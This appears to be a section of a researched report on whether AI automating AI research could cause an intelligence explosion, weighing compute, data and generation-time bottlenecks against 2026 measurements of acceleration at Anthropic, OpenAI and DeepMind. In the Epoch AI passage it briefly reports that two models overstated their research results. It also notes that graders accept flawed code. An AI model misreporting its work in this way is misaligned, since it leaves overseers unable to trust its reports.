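In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI did all AI research and r were between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But this assumes that nothing else runs short. AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, data for training, and time to build each new system, and more research labour doesn't automatically supply any of these.

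### More researchers, the same computers

Testing a new training method usually means training a model, which requires chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. If the number of chips stayed fixed, each AI researcher would have roughly a thousandth of the computing power a human researcher now has for experiments, or even less because the same chips would also have to run the AI researchers.

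How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ. If it is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by designing better ones, stopping failures early and learning more from small tests. If it is low, most of them end up waiting for a machine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies when AI can replace human researchers completely but computing power stays fixed:

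- If σ is above 1, the usual test applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because AI adds to only one of the two inputs. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, r must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also produce one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

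Here σ is estimated from how companies responded to changing prices. Suppose computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If companies then use twice as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.6, and if they use the same amount, σ is 0. The data consist of 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

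The simplest version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

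The two versions disagree because one measures the price of computing power and the other measures the price of an experiment of a given size relative to the largest training runs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if it could easily replace labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so an experiment of a given relative size became more expensive. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while those runs become a hundred times larger, such an experiment costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting more expensive probably can't easily replace it with labour.

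Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. In the second version, this means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The data therefore contain no variation in the input that might be scarce, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

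### How low is the ceiling?

A σ below 1 prevents unlimited acceleration, but the ceiling could still be very high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much faster than today AI software could improve with unlimited AI researchers but fixed computing power. The table converts his results to σ, giving labour and computing power equal weight.

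| Elasticity between labour and computing power (σ) | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

At Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate of 0.89, the maximum is over 300 times today's speed, so computing power would hardly matter at first. Their estimate near 0 implies almost no speedup.

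Estimates for other parts of the economy mostly imply a maximum between 2 and 100. Davidson thinks they understate what AI researchers could do. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

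Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments with the same computing power. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, the company can train twice as many. This doesn't help if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since those runs keep growing. But he points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the preceding decade, and progress in algorithms did not slow. He concluded in 2025 that σ was probably between 0.83 and 1, and gave a 10–40% chance that AI software could improve at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

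The past decade is good evidence against a σ near 0, but larger training runs may have made new algorithms more valuable, which would have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

### Improvements that need large computers

In Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, James Tillman and Davidson discuss algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the older design it replaced needs about 6 times as much computing power to match it in a tiny training run of 10^15 operations, 28 times as much at 10^17 operations, and about 91 times as much at the scale researchers were using in 2017.

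This makes discoveries worth less to AI researchers who share fixed hardware, and it also makes the best ones harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that an important improvement may look modest until someone spends a lot of computing power on it. One change in how developers balance the size of a model against the amount of training data makes no difference at 10^20 operations but reduces the computing power needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more. A researcher with a small budget would have had no reason to adopt it. A University of Chicago team's literature survey, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

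Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 if training runs grew as they did in reality, but only 155 times more efficient if training runs stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate makes progress look faster than it usually was, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer alone.

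In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson suggests that progress might be half as fast if training runs stayed the same size. That would halve r, which "could very plausibly block" a software explosion. Even Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the highest central estimate in the earlier comparison, would fall to about 0.95.

However, Forethought points out that dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. If larger computers allow kinds of improvement that can't be found on smaller ones, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find on the computers of the 2030s. If an explosion began after another few years of building data centres, AI researchers might have many untried ideas to work through. Researchers can also predict some large-scale results from much smaller tests, and AI might get better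 at this. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The most useful new evidence would be records of how well companies' small experiments have predicted the results of their large ones.

### Training data above human level

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt problems and learn from their successful attempts.

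Davidson argues in the same Forethought article that a shortage of data would slow a software explosion but not stop it. He expects the quantity of data to matter little because software progress largely means getting the same performance from less data and computing power, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is more of a problem. AI companies now filter out poor text and pay experts to demonstrate difficult work. Once AI is better than those experts, companies will have no better human examples to collect. AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual.

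New techniques would cause a further delay. Today's models can work with the transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it. A technique newly invented by an AI system would have no such literature. Because AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something new, it might initially be worse at using its own invention than at using the method it replaced. Davidson calls this initial disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

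Davidson expects these data problems to lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

This holds only if the handicap stays the same. How much it could grow without stopping the acceleration depends on r. In the example, each improvement takes half as long as the one before, so the handicap would have to double every time to cancel the acceleration. But if r is 1.07, as in Tadepalli's baseline, and λ is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 96% as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 5% with each doubling would be enough to cancel the acceleration. Davidson gives reasons to expect the handicap to stay roughly constant,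 but they are not precise enough to rule out an increase that small.

### Data that does not exist yet

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that for most tasks outside coding there is no record of people doing the task, only of people writing about it. Reed compares training a language model on such material to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Being able to learn from a thousand times fewer examples would not help an AI system learn a task for which there are no examples.

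Reed also doesn't think that AI companies can simulate the missing experience. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The rules of chess are known and the winner is obvious. In business or politics, the result depends on how customers, rivals and voters respond, and nobody knows that until they do. An AI system that practised inside a data centre would improve at whatever tests its developers had built. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known coding test. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

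Davidson replies that the method used to train a network often generalises well, even though the trained network itself generalises badly. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. AI researchers could therefore develop a learning method that needs few examples, then test it on very different digital tasks. If a thousand people in some occupation recorded their work for four months, the method could learn from over 300 years of experience. Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell which learning method was best without trying them on real problems.

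Reed's objection is strong, but it applies more to what an explosion would produce than to whether the loop could run. AI research is unusual because its records, tools and most of its tests are already inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues' model separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. In this model, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate on its own while broad abilities do not. So a forecaster can expect AI research to speed up sharply and still agree with Reed that cures and AI-run companies would take much longer.

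### How long one round takes

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and the new model cannot help design its successor during that time. Eth and Davidson treat this delay and fixed computing power as the two major obstacles to a software explosion. They suggest training could get faster as algorithms become more efficient. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

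Ord shows that the delay changes the mathematics of the debate. The growth law treats improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next, but in practice the loop works in rounds. Ord compares it to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker, which rises in steps because each increase in sound has to travel through the air before the microphone picks it up. If the microphone is 30 metres away, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. A round of AI development may last months, so the steps are much harder to ignore.

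He calls the length of a round the generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains from all the rounds together add up to more than any fixed amount.

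The table shows four ways in which the length of a round could change, starting from one year.

| Length of successive rounds (years) | Time for 5 rounds | Time for 20 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 years | 20 years | 1,000 years | never |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 7.5 years | never |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
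| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, but never under a week | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 21 years | never |

Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet the Zeno condition, so A would be infinite after two years even if each round added only the same fixed amount. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on shrink too slowly to meet it.

Any minimum length for a round rules out singular growth, however large the gains are. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months, and successive models are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times better than the one before. Capability's doubling time shrinks towards zero, but there are still only four rounds a year, and each multiplies A by a finite number. Growth is therefore super-exponential, but A never becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, and Ord regards it as the normal result of a strong feedback loop with real delays.

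However, Ord's distinction is a poor guide to speed. In the first of two processes he compares, which is not singular, rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2,048 after three rounds and a 620-digit number after four, which takes just over two years. In the second, which is singular, the rounds shrink very slightly faster but add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. A takes about a century to reach infinity, and after a million rounds it has risen by only about 14. The first process would be far more alarming to anyone worried about the next few years.

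A rising growth rate also doesn't prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every future date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### One process, several ideal types

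Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. The loops in AI development take anywhere from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to seconds, for changes to the software around a finished model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements unless the slower ones also advance.

He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

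1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. If each still improves AI by about the same percentage, growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off.

Suppose each round improves AI by 50% and at first takes a year. Then AI begins to speed up the work, and each round takes 10% less time than the one before. After about nine years and 24 rounds, AI is 17,000 times better and a round takes a month. If rounds cannot get any shorter, AI then improves about 130-fold a year. If AI cannot become more than a trillion times better than it was at the start, it reaches that limit in less than four more years.

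Forecasters looking at different parts of this history would draw different conclusions. During the first phase, an economist would see a steady state. During the second, a curve fitted to the data would reach infinity ten years after the speedup began, and it would match the data until less than a year before that date. Someone arriving in the third phase would see another steady state, much faster than the first, and might think technology had jumped to a new growth mode of the kind Hanson describes. The whole history would look like an S-curve. In Fisher and Severini's terms, innovations first keep pace with bottlenecks, then outgrow them, then keep pace again at a higher speed, and finally fall behind. But Ord is guessing that a minimum round length gives steady percentage growth. If each round added a fixed amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line.

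### Where progress might level off

Ord lists six possible ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** A system with the best possible design would still have limited energy and matter, and expanding beyond the solar system would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
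- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much worse use of its computing power than some other design would.
- **Training data.** A highly intelligent system may lack the information it needs to learn certain skills.
- **The starting system.** Progress may stop earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process.

People sometimes assume that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. If one of the other ceilings came first, two explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels. Nobody has reliably estimated how high any of these ceilings is. In the podcast episode, Forethought discusses one estimate of how efficient AI could become, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate.

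Cunningham and colleagues describe a more ordinary way for an acceleration to end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the total computing power needed can fall by no more than half. They call the result a "growth spurt" and think AI is likely to cause some, because it will help much more with the parts of the work where results are quick to check.

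None of these limits would necessarily make AI progress safe. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress at human speed into every year and bring many of the same dangers. A shortage of computing power might not prevent such a speedup. Davidson calculates that one is possible in principle whenever σ is above about 0.77, well below the level needed for an explosion.

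## What measured AI progress shows

In 2026, AI companies began to publish data on the speed of their own research. At Anthropic, AI capabilities have recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress that year. Part of the disagreement comes from how each company measures progress, and the evidence for Anthropic's speed-up covers too short a period to show what kind of path its progress is following.

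### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

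The main measurement uses scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
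| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been more capable than their scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

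Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty. The 80% figure relies more on METR's judgement than the 1.9 figure, which comes from scores that METR could plot. Both figures mainly concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

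Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

On balance, these figures are strong evidence that AI capabilities are not stagnating, and fairly good evidence that they are no longer improving at the old steady pace. They are much weaker evidence about whether the new pace will last.

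### How much help a doubling takes

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each accounted for half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If software accounted for two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

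Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Under these assumptions, doubling labour alone makes software progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Even that is enough only at first, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that the increase needed by October 2026 is about tenfold, and Anthropic's employees informally put it at about twelvefold. This agreement is encouraging but weak, since people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. If labour replaced experiments less easily than Cotra assumes, the required increase would be larger, or no increase would be enough.

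Which path progress follows depends partly on how AI's contribution changes over time. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up, then gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to hold progress at the new speed, and grow faster still to accelerate it further.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

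In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of log-perplexity, or loss, during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki also proposed that AI developers use loss to set shared safety limits.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next and reverses the sign of the result. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 40%, for example, has a loss of 0.92.

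The table converts several losses into that kind of typical probability. The losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

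Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

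This doesn't mean OpenAI's models are gaining capabilities seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models became far more useful in that time, mainly because OpenAI improved the later stages of training and taught them to reason at length before answering. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress.

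In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much this matters for open models, which anyone can download. Among open models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress in these models happened without any change in loss.

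The ratio of seven is also sensitive to small errors in the old rate, which was close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.044 a year before 2026, the ratio would be 3.5. An error of that size is possible. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. It could not explain the fall since February 2026 unless OpenAI changed how it divides text again. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

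Loss and capability scores also differ in timing. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend while two capability indexes did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, such as by reasoning for longer. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss record is good evidence that pretraining has sped up but weak evidence that overall capability has.

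### Half of the tasks, unevenly

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, shows more directly how much research AI can do. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one did not affect the other, agents would complete both only about 20% of the time. People would have to step in on the rest, so the weakest skill would limit how much AI could do alone.

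OpenAI had warned about this gap in September in *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title. The report said that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with those figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) likewise finds that agents at OpenAI and Google complete much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

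A success rate that doubles in seven months supports the view that AI's contribution to research is growing quickly. An explosion requires such growth, but it could also merely offset the increasing difficulty of research.

### Evidence against a speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI already wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

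This is the clearest recent evidence for steady growth, and it shows that a company can hand over most of its coding to AI without progressing any faster. But in an interview soon afterward, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

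The two statements may be compatible. If research gets harder each year, AI can account for a large part of the year's gains while the pace stays the same, because the pace would have fallen without AI. AI's effect could also have grown between the report and the interview. DeepMind could help settle this by publishing its index scores for models developed since October.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they had seen the human method.

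These results suggest that finding good research ideas was still a bottleneck. They are compatible with METR's findings because AI can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to try. In that case progress should get faster for a while, then depend more and more on the people. But the test covers a single method, and models have improved quickly, so it is better evidence about the division of labour in 2026 than about the limits of what AI can do. It will also be hard to repeat, because each new model may have read about the answer during training.

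### One record, several shapes

Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data. In Ord's example of chess ratings, the same record of progress can have two shapes, and plotting the chance of winning adds a third. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The table assumes that a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, and it ignores draws.

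| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but a forecaster could use them to argue for linear growth, exponential growth or the end of an S-curve without making a calculation error.

OpenAI's success rate works the same way. When it rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, the odds of success rose from about 0.3 to 0.85, or 2.9-fold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would complete 71% of such tasks by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. The gain would shrink from 25 percentage points in the first period to 16 in the second, and someone looking at the percentages might conclude that progress was coming to an end.

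Time horizons can produce the opposite illusion. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, mentions a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work, that horizon implies about a 13% chance of one per hour.

Suppose an agent's chance of failure is 12% an hour in the first year and falls by three percentage points each year. Its time horizon is 5.4 hours in the first year, then 7.3, 11 and 23 hours in the next three. In the fifth year the chance of failure reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Reliability rises in a straight line from 88% an hour to 100%, while the time horizon follows a singular path. An infinite horizon would mean only that the agent no longer fails more often on longer tasks of the kind tested. Its capabilities could still be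 limited, and it could still be unable to help with some kinds of research.

Converting reliability to task length turns a finite limit on reliability into an infinite task length. The conversion isn't logarithmic, so Ord's point that singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale doesn't apply. If a curve fitted to time horizons reaches infinity on some date, that alone is not a reason to expect an explosion on that date.

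Equal increases in task length may not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems using 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could grow quickly for a period partly because AI systems are passing through the range from two to 30 minutes.

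The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Longer tasks bring further problems, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

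The capability index has no natural unit either, so progress is "1.9 times as fast" only if a point now represents as much progress as a point in 2024. Comparing companies partly tests this. If points above some score were easier to gain, every company's trend should steepen as its models passed that score. If companies speed up at different scores, something about the companies must have changed.

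### One jump or the start of an explosion

That comparison has led to a rival explanation of METR's result. After the report appeared, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a continuing thread on LessWrong, that OpenAI's progress on the public index had already doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's had done so in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its single change. Anthropic might therefore just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, in which case nobody should expect a series of further doublings.

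Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth measure used unusual coding problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. New training methods can evidently speed up progress on some tasks without a self-improvement loop.

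The reasoning explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI contributed to the change in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view that AI causes most of the speed-up now, but METR's evidence for that is mostly secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in capability when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with no change in the rate of progress. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

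A mixture of the two remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. On this reading, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain from larger models.

A year of data is not enough to decide between these accounts. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 29 in the year after October 2025. dprkay uses the new rate, and the old one follows from METR's ratio. The table shows three paths that reach the same level after 12 months. On the first, a one-time boost wears off, with the extra speed halving every six months. On the second, progress switches at once to a higher constant rate. On the third, progress starts at the old rate and speeds up by the same percentage every month.

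| Path after October 2025 | Points gained after 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost that wears off | 17 | 29 | 39 | 48 |
| New steady rate | 15 | 29 | 44 | 58 |
| Continuing acceleration | 10 | 29 | 63 | 125 |

After six months, the steady and accelerating paths are about four points apart. That is a small gap when a company releases only a few comparable models a year, some larger than others. In each of two pairs of models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same system, the scores differ by more than one and a half points. By April 2027, however, continuing acceleration would put the index about 20 points above the steady path, which would be easy to see. Telling a steady rate from a fading boost would probably take until late 2027 or longer.

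A self-improvement loop can also double the pace permanently without causing an explosion. In the growth law, p is the strength of the loop, meaning that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the yearly flow of improvements by p per cent. If staff, chips and other outside inputs add x per cent a year to that flow, software growth settles at x/(1 − p) per cent a year. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 doubles that steady rate from 1.25x to 2.5x per cent a year.

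Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the loop's current strength, p, was also about 0.6 of what it needs to sustain itself. If that is right, AI could be responsible for most of a doubling even though its contribution is too weak to cause runaway growth. This is little reassurance, because each further doubling takes a smaller improvement in the loop than the last. The next would require p to rise to 0.8, the one after that would require only 0.9, and at 1 growth would never settle. A series of faster steady paths could therefore turn into an explosion with little warning.

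Several observations would help to tell a faster steady path from the early part of an explosion:

- **A second increase at the same company.** If reasoning training caused Anthropic's speed-up, its trend should stay straight at the new rate. A further rise in the rate, without faster growth in computing power, would favour the loop.
- **A new speed-up at OpenAI.** OpenAI adopted reasoning training first, so nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason for its capability scores to accelerate again. The faster fall in its loss could be the first sign of this, but only if capability follows.
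- **Growth in AI's contribution.** Regular tests of how much faster researchers work with AI would show whether the gain has levelled off, is growing at a constant percentage rate, or is growing ever faster. By Cotra's reasoning, even a constant pace of progress requires some growth.
- **A slower increase in computing power.** If a company's computing power stopped growing so fast and its progress kept accelerating, more hardware could not be the explanation. If progress slowed at the same time, the loop would still depend heavily on outside inputs.

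Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report without waiting for any of these observations. That can be reasonable even if progress follows the steady path. If the speed of progress doubles, a capability that was four years away is now two years away, with no further acceleration needed.

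## How the assumed path drives AI forecasts

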